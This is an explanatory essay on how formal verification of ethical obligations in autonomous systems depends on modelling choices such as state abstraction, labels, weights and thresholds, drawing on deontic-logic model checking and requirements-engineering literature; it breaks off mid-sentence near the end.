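# Who chooses the state abstraction when AI ethical compliance is formally verified

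## What is claimed when an AI system is verified as ethical?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. It began in the 1960s as a way to show that computer programs do what their designers specified. Researchers in a small field called formal machine ethics now use the same tools to prove that an autonomous machine keeps an ethical obligation. Their results are theorems, and what the theorems cover depends on decisions someone made before the proof began.

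The claim "the drone avoids the playground with probability at least 0.75" is strictly about a model, which is a mathematical description of the drone and its surroundings. The model consists of states. A state is everything the model records about the situation at one moment, which here might be only the map square the drone is over. Some states carry a label, a yes-or-no fact such as "playground". Someone then uses the labels to write the specification, the property to be proved, in a formal language: with probability at least 0.75, no state labelled "playground" ever occurs. If the model is finite, the proof is usually done by a model checker, a program that explores every behaviour of the model to decide whether the specification holds. The result always has the form "in model M, property P holds", so it is a result about the model, however much computation is done.

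A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a common model of a machine in an uncertain setting. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses one for a drone in wind, with a reward of 10 for reaching a hospital and a penalty of 1 for every other space. Suppose a route passes the playground twice, and the model gives a 10% chance each time that a gust carries the drone over it. The chance of avoiding the playground throughout is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the specification holds. If the model instead gives a 15% chance for the same drone in the same wind, the chance of avoiding it falls to 0.85 × 0.85, about 0.72, and the specification fails.

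Published claims have the same structure. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, describes three earlier projects. Dennis and colleagues verified that an agent selects the most ethical plan available, meaning the one ranked highest by a policy that somebody supplied. Priya and Rao write properties such as fairness and explainability as formulas and verify systems against them. Ghosh and Smith sort actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden inside a simplified model, and run a model checker on a drone case study. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) concerns software that draws conclusions about mental health from financial data. It defines a supervising agent that "ensures that any supervised system satisfies the formalised ethical constraints", so the claim covers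 those constraints only as they were formalised.

### Facts and obligations

The claim that the drone avoids the playground is a claim of fact within its model. Machine ethics also needs claims about what a machine ought to do. The usual logics of verification have operators for "always" and "at some point" but cannot express claims of this kind. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) compares four sentences about a car, no two of which are equivalent. "The car will eventually change lanes" may be true only because the car hits a slippery patch. "The car sees to it that it changes lanes" means that the car chose to change lanes. "The car can change lanes" describes an ability, and "the car ought to change lanes" describes an obligation.

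A logic of fact, in which □ means "necessarily", is unsuitable for expressing "ought". In such a logic □p implies p, since whatever is necessarily so is so. If □ meant "ought", this rule would say that whatever ought to happen does happen, which is plainly wrong. A more serious problem arises once the car has broken a rule and the designer wants to know what it should do next, for example when it is already in the oncoming lane. In a logic of fact, "necessarily p" and "not p" contradict each other, and everything follows from a contradiction. The logic would therefore permit any action when the designer most needs a definite answer.

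Deontic logics, which philosophers developed for reasoning about norms, have operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. They drop the rule that "obligatory p" implies p. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a deontic logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, which assigns a numerical value to each possible future. Roughly, an agent ought to see to it that A when each of its best available actions guarantees A. The values are an input, so a modeller who changes them may change what the machine ought to do.

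A "verified obligation" can therefore mean a machine-checked result that, in a given model, an agent ought to bring something about, or a result that the agent does bring it about. In the first sense, a car might have a verified obligation and violate it on every trip.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

Software engineers met the gap between model and world long before anyone tried to verify ethics. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave an influential account of it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions for students, takes its entries from that paper. The machine is the programmed computer that someone is going to build. The environment is the part of the world that matters to the project. What the customer wants, the requirement R, is a condition on the environment; as Zave puts it, where requirements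 are concerned the environment is the only thing. Domain assumptions, E, describe how the environment behaves regardless of the machine. The machine's specification, S, describes what the machine must do at the points where it touches the environment, its sensors and switches. (This is a narrower use of "specification" than the one above, where it meant whatever property is to be proved.) The scheme then demands

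E, S ⊢ R

which means that R must follow from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a lift. The requirement is that the car should rise to a floor and stop there. The machine can only switch a motor and read sensors, so the argument that it meets the requirement needs facts about the shaft. The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor going on. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it. When the motor goes off, the car rises another 8 inches and stops. Given these facts, a simple program can turn the motor on, wait for the sensor, and turn the motor off. The car then stops 0.25 inches below the floor.

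If the brakes wear until the car runs on for 12 inches, it stops almost four inches too high and a passenger trips. The program still meets its specification, and the deduction from E and S to R is still valid, but E is now false. A proof checks that the requirement follows from the assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true.

For the drone, E contains the map and the behaviour of the wind, S is the flight program, and R is that the drone stays clear of the playground. An MDP combines E and the machine in one table of probabilities, which makes the assumptions about the environment easier to overlook. The drone may also make these assumptions false over time, for example if children learn to run out and wave at it. Jackson insists that E must describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, and warns that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard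 to predict.

Some requirements cannot be met by any program because the sensors do not provide the necessary information. Jackson imagines a rule that a lift should cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot identify which passenger pressed which button. A drone required to take extra care around children has the same problem if its camera cannot distinguish a child from an adult.

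Labels need to be justified separately. Jackson wants each basic term to have a designation, which is a rule in ordinary language for recognising what the term refers to in the world. "Mother of" is a poor term because it is unclear whether it includes stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and "genetic mother of" is better. No such rule is perfect, and a claim that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than the rules it relies on. Jackson illustrates what can happen without a designation with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open because the indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Anyone who labels a state "harm" or "consent" has a harder job than the panel's designers, because people disagree about the recognition rule itself as well as about the borderline cases.

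### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected off the rising moon. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the air marshal in command needed about 15 to 20 minutes to check the warning. Khrushchev was in New York at the time, the system was new, and nobody fired. Borning (1987) notes that American early-warning computers mistakenly showed incoming missiles on several occasions, including this one.

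In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Smith places a model between the program and the world. Anyone who writes a program must first choose a model, which has to leave things out to be useful. For example, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal rely on a model of traffic that bicycles do not fit, yet they control junctions that bicycles use. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to models, but Smith wrote that there was no theory at all of how models relate to the world.

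Verification establishes that a program agrees with its specification, where both are written in terms of the same model. It does not check that model against the world. Smith thought it misleading, even immoral, to call this agreement "correctness", and proposed "relative consistency" instead. If someone had formally specified the 1960 system and proved that the program met the specification, there is no reason to think that either would have accounted for the moon.

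A specification can also fail to capture its author's intention even when it makes no mistake about the world. Smith's example is a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, a program proved correct may return 1 and 14. If the specification forbids the number 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Similarly, the drone avoids the playground with probability 1 if it never takes off.

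Adding clauses to a specification helps only up to a point. A buyer who specifies a refrigerator by temperature, power, cost and volume will probably forget to say that it must not fling projectiles when the door opens, or to exclude upside-down use. Engineers handle part of this by stating an operational design domain, the conditions of use under which they argue the system is safe, but somebody still has to think of those conditions.

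Smith's estimate that program proofs could handle several hundred lines of code is now far too low. But the argument about models doesn't depend on that number, because a longer proof is still a proof about a model. Smith also granted that proving programs correct is useful, because it forces designers to spell out the model and they find many bugs in the process. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has since made a similar argument in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. Leveson writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", while "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

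Experience with the working system can show whether a model fits the world, and Smith relies on it. Smith's claim that this fit cannot be checked from within the model applies to proofs and to simulations, which run on the same models. Engineers can measure conformance, the agreement between a model's behaviour and the real system's within a stated tolerance, and can set out the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. They want a faithful model, one that represents what matters in the situation, which the model at Thule did not do even though it ran without error.

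How much such evidence can show depends on the subject. Smith expected modelling to work best where the objects and relationships are already defined, as in a warehouse inventory, and badly where human intentions are involved, as they are in most obligations to other people. Open-ended AI, such as a general-purpose language-model agent, is even harder to model, because nobody lists its tasks, actions and surroundings in advance.

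One option is to claim less. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) places no limits on what the environment may do and verifies only the software agent that makes the decisions. The aim is to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes will lead to a bad situation, where a "belief" is an entry in its stored information. The paper argues that nobody has a precise model of the real world, and that we also judge people by whether they acted competently on what they knew. A gust of wind cannot invalidate such a guarantee, which is a real advantage. But the beliefs typically depend on yes-or-no alerts that some measurement has crossed a threshold, and a person sets the threshold. If the "too close" alert comes on at one metre where three are needed, the proof still holds and the agent counts as "innocent", in the paper's word, even if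 it injures a pedestrian.

### The choices that come before the proof

Before a model checker can run, someone has to settle at least the following:

- States are the situations that count as different in the model.
- Labels are the yes-or-no facts about states from which the specification is built, so that no specification can forbid a harm that has no label.
- Actions are the options open to the machine in each state, and an option that the modeller omits can never turn out to be obligatory.
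- Agents are the parties whose choices the model represents; anyone else appears as an obstacle or a chance event, or does not appear.
- Values are the numbers that rank outcomes, such as the drone's 10 for the hospital.
- Probabilities are the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state.
- The time horizon is the period over which the property has to hold, whether one flight or the machine's working life.
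- Thresholds are the cut-offs that turn a number into a verdict, such as the 0.75 in the claim about the playground.

Choosing the states usually means choosing a state abstraction, a rule that maps many detailed situations to one state of a simpler model and so discards the differences between them. A rule that cuts a continuous quantity such as speed or distance into finitely many cells is called a discretisation. Some abstractions are conservative, which means that the simpler model contains every behaviour of the detailed one and perhaps more. This prevents behaviour from being lost in the simplification, but it does not help if the moon was already missing from the detailed model.

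The choices of threshold and horizon interact, and logic does not determine which horizon is right. A threshold of 0.75 for a single flight allows one flight in four to pass over the playground. A drone that avoids the playground on 99 flights out of 100 easily meets that threshold. But if its flights are independent, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding the playground on 100 flights in a row, so it fails the same threshold when the horizon is 100 flights.

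More than one person usually makes this decision. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar signals, the computer companies get six radar patterns to respond to, and a technician writes a program that reacts to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. The technician's program is the part that someone could prove correct. If "correct" means doing what was intended, Smith asks whether the intention that counts is the technician's or the one that people looking back after twenty years would say there should have been.

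## How does a model checker decide what a machine ought to do?

In 2001, John Horty set out a deontic logic called Dominance Act Utilitarianism. In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote the first model checker for it and ran it on a self-driving car's controller. The car's obligations depended on a few arrows and numbers in the model, and the definitions explain why.

### Actions as sets of futures

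The logic represents time as a tree. Each point in the tree is a moment, and a history is one complete branch that continues forever into the future. Several histories are possible at any moment. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. When a car brakes, it rules out some histories, but many remain because other drivers have yet to choose.

H is the set of all histories possible at a moment, |A| is the set of those in which A is true, and K is the set of those still possible given the car's action. The car sees to it that A if K ⊆ |A|, which means that A is true however things turn out after the action. By this definition, the car also sees to it that two and two make four, because that is true in every history. A second, deliberate sense excludes such cases by also requiring that |A| ≠ H, which means that A was not already guaranteed to be true.

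The modeller then gives every history a value. Action K dominates action L if, whatever the other agents do, every history K leaves open is worth at least as much as every history L leaves open, and the reverse does not hold. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The car ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

Suppose a car can yield or not yield. Yielding leads to collision-free futures worth 5 or 7. Not yielding leads either to a quick pass worth 4 or to a collision worth 1. The worst result of yielding is better than the best result of not yielding, so yielding is the only optimal action, and the car ought to see to it that it does not collide. If the modeller instead values the quick pass at 6, neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. Since not yielding may end in a collision, the obligation disappears, even though the collision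 is still worth 1 and is still the worst outcome.

Permission is the absence of an obligation to the contrary. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain it as being able to ensure A without violating any obligation, but their definition requires only that one optimal action leave open one history in which A is true. Under this definition, the formula for "the car is permitted to see to it that it collides" is true in the example with the value of 6, so it would be misleading to read a verified permission as moral approval.

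### The algorithm

No program can inspect endless histories one at a time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore start from a finite graph of states joined by edges, where each edge has an action and a numerical weight. A further function combines the weights along a path into the value of a history. To decide whether the car ought to see to it that A, the program works as follows:

1. For each action available now, it makes a version of the graph in which the car must begin with that action.
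2. It finds the highest and lowest values of any path through that version.
3. It discards every action whose highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
4. For each action that is left, it uses an ordinary model checker to test whether A holds on every path that begins with it. One failure is enough to defeat the obligation.

Only the last step is verification in the usual sense. The first three steps work out which actions count as best, and the result depends largely on the weights.

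The ranking of histories also depends on the function that combines the weights. If each weight is the time left before a collision, taking the minimum ranks a history by its closest call, so a drive with one near miss ranks level with a drive that has a hundred equally near ones. Under the long-run average, anything that happens only in the first hour has no effect on the ranking. The logic allows either function, so the modeller has to choose.

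A subtler choice is whether another driver counts as an agent. Suppose yielding is worth 10 if the other driver is calm and 3 if the driver is aggressive, while not yielding is worth 8 if the driver is calm and 1 if aggressive. If the driver counts as an agent, Horty's definition compares the car's actions separately for each thing the driver might do. Yielding is better in both cases, so it dominates, and the car ought to yield. But if the model treats the driver as a source of uncertainty, the comparison is between ranges, 3 to 10 against 1 to 8. These overlap, so both actions are optimal and the car has no obligation to yield.

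The program establishes that the car has an obligation, but not that the car meets it. An agent that always takes optimal actions meets all its obligations, but the check does not show that the controller takes such actions. Taking an action that is not optimal can even remove an obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. If staying away today was an optimal action, the logic guarantees that the person ought to go tomorrow. Otherwise, the program works out tomorrow's obligations afresh from the values of the remaining histories, and these obligations may not include the visit, even though it seems obvious that the person still ought to go.

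### Merging onto a highway

For their test case, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adapted a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004 for cars joining and leaving an automated highway. Girault had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses it. To allow for cars that don't use it, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added an edge to a "collision" state from every state except the one in which the car has safely given up on entering.

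The model passed the ordinary checks, which showed that the car can get onto the highway, can reach the exit lane within four steps, and has at least one possible future without a collision. But outside that one safe state, the program found no obligation to avoid collisions, either forever or at the next step. In this logic, an agent has an obligation only if it can guarantee the result, and nothing the car does can rule out a collision with a reckless driver.

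Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried a conditional version: given that no collision ever happens, the car ought to see to it that none happens. This fails too, although it sounds like a tautology. The condition only limits which histories the program compares when it looks for the best actions. For the obligation to hold, those actions must still guarantee safety by themselves, and none can. They conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the drivers as a group.

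That is a coherent position, but it is not how people judge drivers. A driver who cannot rule out being hit still has a duty to take care. The logic can express something weaker, that the car ought not to deliberately ensure a collision, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use this form when they formalise a rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an industry proposal for self-driving cars. The car can meet that obligation with any optimal action that leaves some chance of escape, which is a low standard. The underlying difficulty is that a guarantee is all or nothing, so an edge for a one-in-a-billion accident defeats an obligation as surely as an edge for a likely one. (The probabilistic version of the logic, used for the drone in wind, is more flexible.)

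Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model in two ways. They gave the car a choice between a "civil" merge, after which it always yields, and an "uncivil" one, after which it may not. They also assumed a second car that normally avoids collisions, which let them delete most of the collision edges. The remaining edge applies when the first car refuses to yield and the second is determined to be aggressive. Finally, they tried a different set of weights on the changed model. The results at the point where the car passes the highway entry were:

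| Claim about the car | First model | Second car cooperates, high weight on yielding | Same graph, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ought not to collide at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| It may refrain from deliberately driving defensively | Yes | No | Yes |
| It may deliberately drive aggressively | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" in the second row of the first model is vacuous, though a reader who saw only the verdict would not know this. Every path from that point in the first graph has the car waiting for right of way, so the car cannot count as waiting deliberately, and the permission holds whatever the weights are.

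The roads, the cars and the possible accidents are the same in the last two columns. Under the new weights, refusing to yield becomes one of the optimal actions, so the obligation not to collide disappears and aggressive driving becomes permitted. Girault supplied the controller, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas decided where collisions were possible, how the second driver would behave and what each step was worth. They made these choices openly, to demonstrate the effect of the weights.

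They still learned something by imagining that the car was an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. The first model permitted this. After they set the weights to make civil cruising the best action, the ambulance no longer had permission to leave early, because every optimal history kept it on the highway for at least one more step. A designer who wanted polite driving might not have foreseen that, and a model checker is good at finding such side effects.

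The verdict, though, is not independent evidence of what the car ought to do. As a next step, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose software that adjusts the weights automatically until the model has a given obligation. The designer would choose the obligation first, and the software would then set the weights to produce it. The proof would confirm that the model matches the designer's decision, but it could not support that decision.

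### Rankings and labels supplied by hand

Other researchers leave out the calculation and supply the moral ranking directly. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith make all the ethical judgments when they label the actions by hand, before the model checker runs. The checker takes these labels as given. In their example, an unmanned aircraft taxis past obstacles to take off, and turning right at a certain distance is forbidden if an obstacle is there. Their algorithm deletes the forbidden steps from the model, and the model checker then checks properties such as whether some path still leads to take-off.

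*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) uses a policy that ranks ethical principles by seriousness. Each principle describes something that it is unethical to cause or allow. The agent prefers plans that violate fewer and less serious principles. The proof that it picks the best available plan holds only "to the best of its beliefs", which depend on the sensors.

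In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tested this approach in a laboratory with two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a human. It stayed still in two of the five experiments and walked towards an object designated as dangerous in the other three. The other robot predicted where the first was heading and could step into its path to stop it. The researchers used Asimov's three laws of robotics, from science fiction, as the code of ethics because the laws are familiar, not because they thought them adequate.

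The model checker checked every combination of comparisons the robot might face, such as "plan 1 keeps the human safer than plan 2", and confirmed that the robot's choices always followed the laws in order. With two plans, each proof took less than a minute. With three, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week. Each proof took about three days once they added assumptions, such as that if plan 1 is safer than plan 2 and plan 2 is safer than plan 3, then plan 1 is safer than plan 3. They argue informally for these assumptions but warn that such assumptions are not guaranteed to hold in general.

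The proof contains comparisons but no distances. In most of the experiments, the robot treated the human as at risk within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object. For the last experiment, Bremner and colleagues added rules about waiting and walking, and cut the distance to 1 metre because the new rules did not work properly in such a small arena. The robot then intercepted the human much closer to the danger. The laws hold in the proof at either distance, because the threshold is applied before the comparisons reach the part of the program they verified.

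Like Fisher, Dennis and Webster in 2013, Bremner and colleagues aim to show only that the robot acts for the right reasons. The proof shouldn't be expected to show more than that, but the experiments show how much lies outside it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an earlier check of a related robot, which modelled the arena as a grid of five squares by five. According to Bremner and colleagues, that model's probabilities were very different from those in the experiments.

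A ranking can also go wrong when everyone agrees on the facts and the values. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that would not evacuate its residents from a fire at night. They had given the residents' safety a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The residents needed light to see their way out, so "lights on", which counted as a bad effect because its value was negative, was a means to their safety. The home therefore ruled out the evacuation plan, although the plan's total value was 9.

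The likely repair is to attach the −1 to the electricity consumed, as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 is then a side effect and no longer a means of escape, so the plan becomes permissible. The fire, the total and the moral theory stay the same. Dennis and Fisher report that the researchers who built the system could not agree on a satisfactory solution at the time, but are now moving towards this one.

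They argue from this case that approval of a model by the people affected is not enough. The entries looked sensible, and many readers would have missed what followed from them. They propose adding specific scenarios with a clear right answer, such as "in a fire, evacuate whether it is day or night", and verifying those as well. This is a good safeguard, but it covers only the scenarios somebody thinks of.

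Moving a system to a new setting raises the same problem. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues attach a condition to each set of values, so that poor visibility in a home can count as −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. They proved that, in every combination of contexts they defined, whenever their agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. If the smoke detector fails, the agent has no such belief, and the proven property does not require it to act.

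One reasoner from Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues follows Kant's rule against using a person merely as a means. It will switch on a games console to keep the children quiet while a parent wraps presents, but not while the parent watches television, because in the model the children benefit from the presents and not from the television. The researchers concede in a footnote that one could dispute this.

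### Can the ethics be separated from the model?

Values can enter through many parts of a model, and one response is to try to put them all in one place. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give a machine two models. The first is an MDP for the task, which they call "amoral" and descriptive. The second, the ethical context, contains whatever a chosen moral theory needs. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the machine looks for the policy that does best at the task among those that satisfy the moral theory.

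They offer simplified versions of three theories. For divine command theory, the ethical context is a list of forbidden states, which the machine must have no chance of entering. For a theory of duties, it is the penalties for neglecting each duty and a limit on their expected total. For virtue ethics, it is a set of example journeys by a moral driver, and the machine may do only what the driver did in the same state.

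In the simulated city, a road state records the type of road, whether the car's speed is low, normal or high, and whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy. One version of the list of forbidden states contains every high-speed state and every state that combines normal speed with heavy pedestrian traffic. The policy that obeyed this list had a value 21 to 28 per cent lower than that of the best unrestricted policy, depending on the journey.

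The separation has practical benefits. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven experts in planning and robotics to impose the same moral requirements in two ways. When the experts wrote a separate ethical context, all the resulting policies met the requirements and were as efficient as the requirements allowed. When they adjusted the rewards in the task model, most of the policies either violated the requirements or were less efficient than they could have been. Writing the separate context also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45 for adjusting the rewards. Seven people is a small sample, but the result is plausible, since it is hard to set a reward that has to represent both speed and safety.

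The experiment does not test whether the task model is amoral. The experts received that model ready-made, with pedestrian traffic already in it. Every forbidden state must be one of the model's states, and every duty and example journey refers to those states too. If the engineer had left out pedestrian traffic, nobody could have written a rule about slowing down for crowds. Because the model describes traffic only as "light" or "heavy", a rule cannot distinguish one child on the pavement from an empty street if both count as light.

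The probabilities in the supposedly amoral task model also affect the moral verdict. Suppose the penalty for driving at normal speed through heavy pedestrian traffic is 10 and the limit on the expected total is 3. In the task model of the simulated city, traffic is heavy 20 per cent of the time, so a car that always takes one such road at normal speed, and neglects no other duty, has an expected penalty of 2 and complies. If the true figure is 40 per cent, the expected penalty is 4 and the same driving breaks the limit.

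So the ethical context is separate from the task model's objective, and nobody has to trade travel time against pedestrian safety within a single reward, but it still uses the task model's states and probabilities. In their shorter 2020 paper, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, Svegliato and colleagues originally had an engineer choose the task model and an ethicist choose the ethical context, and they expected this split to reduce implicit value judgements. An ethicist who joins after the engineer has fixed the states can forbid any of them but cannot add one. The arrangement works better if the ethicist can send the task model back to the engineer for changes.

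The later paper gives both jobs to "a developer". Its ethics statement says that compliance is only as good as the models behind it and that their limits should be documented, for example with a note in the owner's manual if a car's ethical framework considers pedestrians but not wildlife. It also says that if no policy satisfies the moral theory, the developer should reconsider the system's moral implications and may change either the ethical context or the task model "if deemed safe".

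## Can redrawing the states change the verdict?

Leaving something such as pedestrian traffic out of the states is the crudest way to affect a verdict. The effects can be subtler when models contain probabilities, because two models can include the same streets, people and dangers and still produce different verdicts.

### Averages instead of ranges

In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adapted Horty's logic to MDPs and called the result Expected Act Utilitarianism. They say that "utilitarian" refers only to the numerical values of futures and does not commit anyone to a particular moral theory.

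The value of a history is now the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. A reward of 10 two steps away therefore counts for 10γ². An action's quality, Q, is the average value of what may follow it, weighted by probability and assuming the agent chooses best at every later step. An action is now optimal if no other action has a higher Q, which is the usual definition in reinforcement learning. As before, the agent ought to do what every optimal action guarantees, so the rewards that someone writes to train an agent also determine its obligations.

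In the example of the driver who may be calm or aggressive, the car had no obligation to yield when the model treated the driver as a source of uncertainty. If the model compares average outcomes instead, yielding is better by 2 whatever the chance that the driver is aggressive, so the car is again obliged to yield. But in most cases the obligation depends on that probability, and the modeller has to supply it.

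The condition A that an agent is obliged to meet can itself include a probability. The highway car had no obligation to avoid collisions because it could not rule them out, but a drone can be obliged to maintain at least a 75% chance of avoiding a playground.

The check first finds the optimal actions with a standard algorithm, value iteration. The algorithm repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of the states that may follow, until the values barely change. PRISM, an existing model checker, then tests A for each optimal action, much as in the program for the highway car.

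The 2022 check fixes only the first action. If A sets a minimum probability, that minimum must hold however the agent behaves afterwards, so a drone that could later choose to fly straight at the playground would have no obligation to avoid it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* deals with this by considering whole policies. Under its definition, the agent ought to do what every policy with the best expected value guarantees. Once a policy is fixed, the model has no choices left, and each event has a single probability.

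### A drone that cannot remember

The drone in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* flies over a grid with a hospital, a playground and a checkpoint. Each action succeeds 70% of the time, and the threshold for the requirements is 0.75. Once the drone reaches the hospital, it stays there and collects the reward of 10 repeatedly, so its total utility can exceed 10. A policy that avoids the playground keeps a utility near 120, while a policy that visits the checkpoint gets less than 40.

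On these figures, the checkpoint looks like the demanding requirement. But according to a footnote, the checkpoint route would be best if the policy could change after the visit. The state is only the square the drone is over, and a policy has one rule for each state. If the rule for a square is "turn towards the checkpoint", the drone turns that way every time it passes, even on its way back.

A small invented example shows the size of the effect. The checkpoint, the start and the hospital are three squares in a row, in that order. The drone moves the way it intends 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, a gust pushes it the opposite way, or leaves it in place if it is at the checkpoint. To have a good chance of visiting the checkpoint, the drone must head that way from the start. It then heads that way every time it returns to the start, so it reaches the hospital only when a gust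 carries it there, which takes 6.7 steps on average.

The state can also record whether the drone has visited the checkpoint yet. "Start square, not visited" and "start square, visited" then become separate states with separate rules, so the drone can head for the checkpoint in the first and for the hospital in the second. The chance of visiting the checkpoint before the hospital is still 70%, but the average flight falls to 3.4 steps. The squares and the wind do not change, and the only drawback is that the model can have up to twice as many states.

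This extra fact does not make the checkpoint obligatory. When utility is a discounted sum of rewards, there is always a best policy that depends only on the present state, so memory cannot raise the highest total the drone can achieve. Memory does change how much reward the drone loses by meeting a requirement that the rewards ignore, and therefore which requirements a designer thinks it can meet without losing too much. If the designer rewards the first visit to the checkpoint, the model needs the remembered fact to distinguish the first visit from the tenth. The drone's obligations may then change too.

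How much reward is lost by meeting a requirement also depends on how well someone searches for a policy. The algorithm in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) starts with a policy that satisfies the requirement and goes through the states one at a time. At each state, it considers only actions that keep the chance of satisfying the requirement high enough, and switches to a better one if it finds one. Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm ends at a local optimum, a policy that no single permitted switch can improve.

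A local optimum can be poor. In one test, a robot in a six-state model needed at least a 30% chance of reaching a particular square. Makarova and Abbas tried every policy and found that the best one that met the requirement was worth 78.71, but the algorithm stopped at one worth 26.03. A designer who saw only the 26.03 would greatly overestimate how much the requirement lowers the achievable value. Occasional random switches helped, but for a stricter requirement about avoiding a hazard, even the best setting reached the true optimum in only 42 runs out of 100. That optimum also depends on how the states are defined, because the search covered only policies with one fixed action in each state.

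In this work, the designer supplies the requirement rather than deriving it from the rewards for the robot's mission. Makarova and Abbas note that the logic implies a second, unwritten reward under which meeting the requirement would be optimal. They acknowledge that this is circular, because writing that reward down would take a criterion for the best futures, and the requirement already is one. The algorithm establishes that the robot satisfies the requirement in the model, without deriving that the robot ought to satisfy it. On the thresholds, Makarova and Abbas ask "why not 0.51? why not 0.99?" and answer that engineers often get such numbers from component failure rates and a wider argument about what is acceptable.

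### Fifty thousand states, twenty-five combinations of labels

The 2024 paper's other model is much larger, with 50,000 states. It represents the cart-pole task, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The labels divide the pole's angle and the cart's position into five equal ranges each, which makes 25 combinations of labels, with an average of 2,000 states per combination.

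A pole that is swinging back towards the vertical can have the same labels as one that is about to fall. The model checker can still predict where each pole will go if the states record speed. But these labels cannot express a rule about speed, such as that the cart must never move fast near the end of the track.

Where the boundaries fall can also change the verdict. In a common version of the task, the controller fails when the pole leans more than 12 degrees either way. The outermost bands begin at 7.2 degrees if the modeller divides that range into equal fifths, and at 6 degrees if the modeller uses quarters. A controller that lets the pole lean as far as 7 degrees therefore satisfies the rule "never enter an outermost band" with fifths but violates it with quarters. The same could happen in an ethically important case, such as when a modeller divides a robot's distance from a pedestrian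 into bands.

The states come from DAC-MDP, a method described in *DeepAveragers* (2020) that builds a finite MDP from recorded experience. It estimates what will happen in a new situation from the k most similar situations in the record, so someone has to choose k and a measure of similarity. In the cart-pole tests in *DeepAveragers*, k = 1 did slightly worse than larger values, and the results were somewhat more sensitive to such settings when data were scarce. For harder tasks, the method measures similarity in a neural network's learned representation, so the network's training helps determine which situations count as alike, possibly without anyone having considered the question. The tests measured the performance of the resulting policies, which is weaker evidence about the probability of any particular labelled event.

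Labels also determine whether an obligation is meaningful. In their 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas asked what an agent in a small grid world ought to do, using the numbers of the squares as labels. Even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 candidate obligations, and most of those that their program randomly generated were trivial. One concerned remaining in square 13 until falling off a cliff. Square 13 is a wall that the agent cannot enter, so the agent met the obligation whatever it did. Four graduate students rated how interesting the obligations were, giving the random ones an average of about 13 out of 100 and those the program chose after learning their preferences about 66. The researchers say that the grid has no ethical content, and that more ethically relevant labels would support ethical obligations more directly.

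### A risk that disappears into an average

Merging states can also hide a danger without removing any label. Suppose a delivery robot's specification limits the risk of a near miss with a pedestrian to 2% in every state. In 95% of encounters the pedestrian is on foot and the risk is 1%. In the other 5% the pedestrian uses a wheelchair, which the robot's sensors detect less reliably, and the risk is 10%.

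If the modeller merges the two situations into one state called "pedestrian ahead", its risk is

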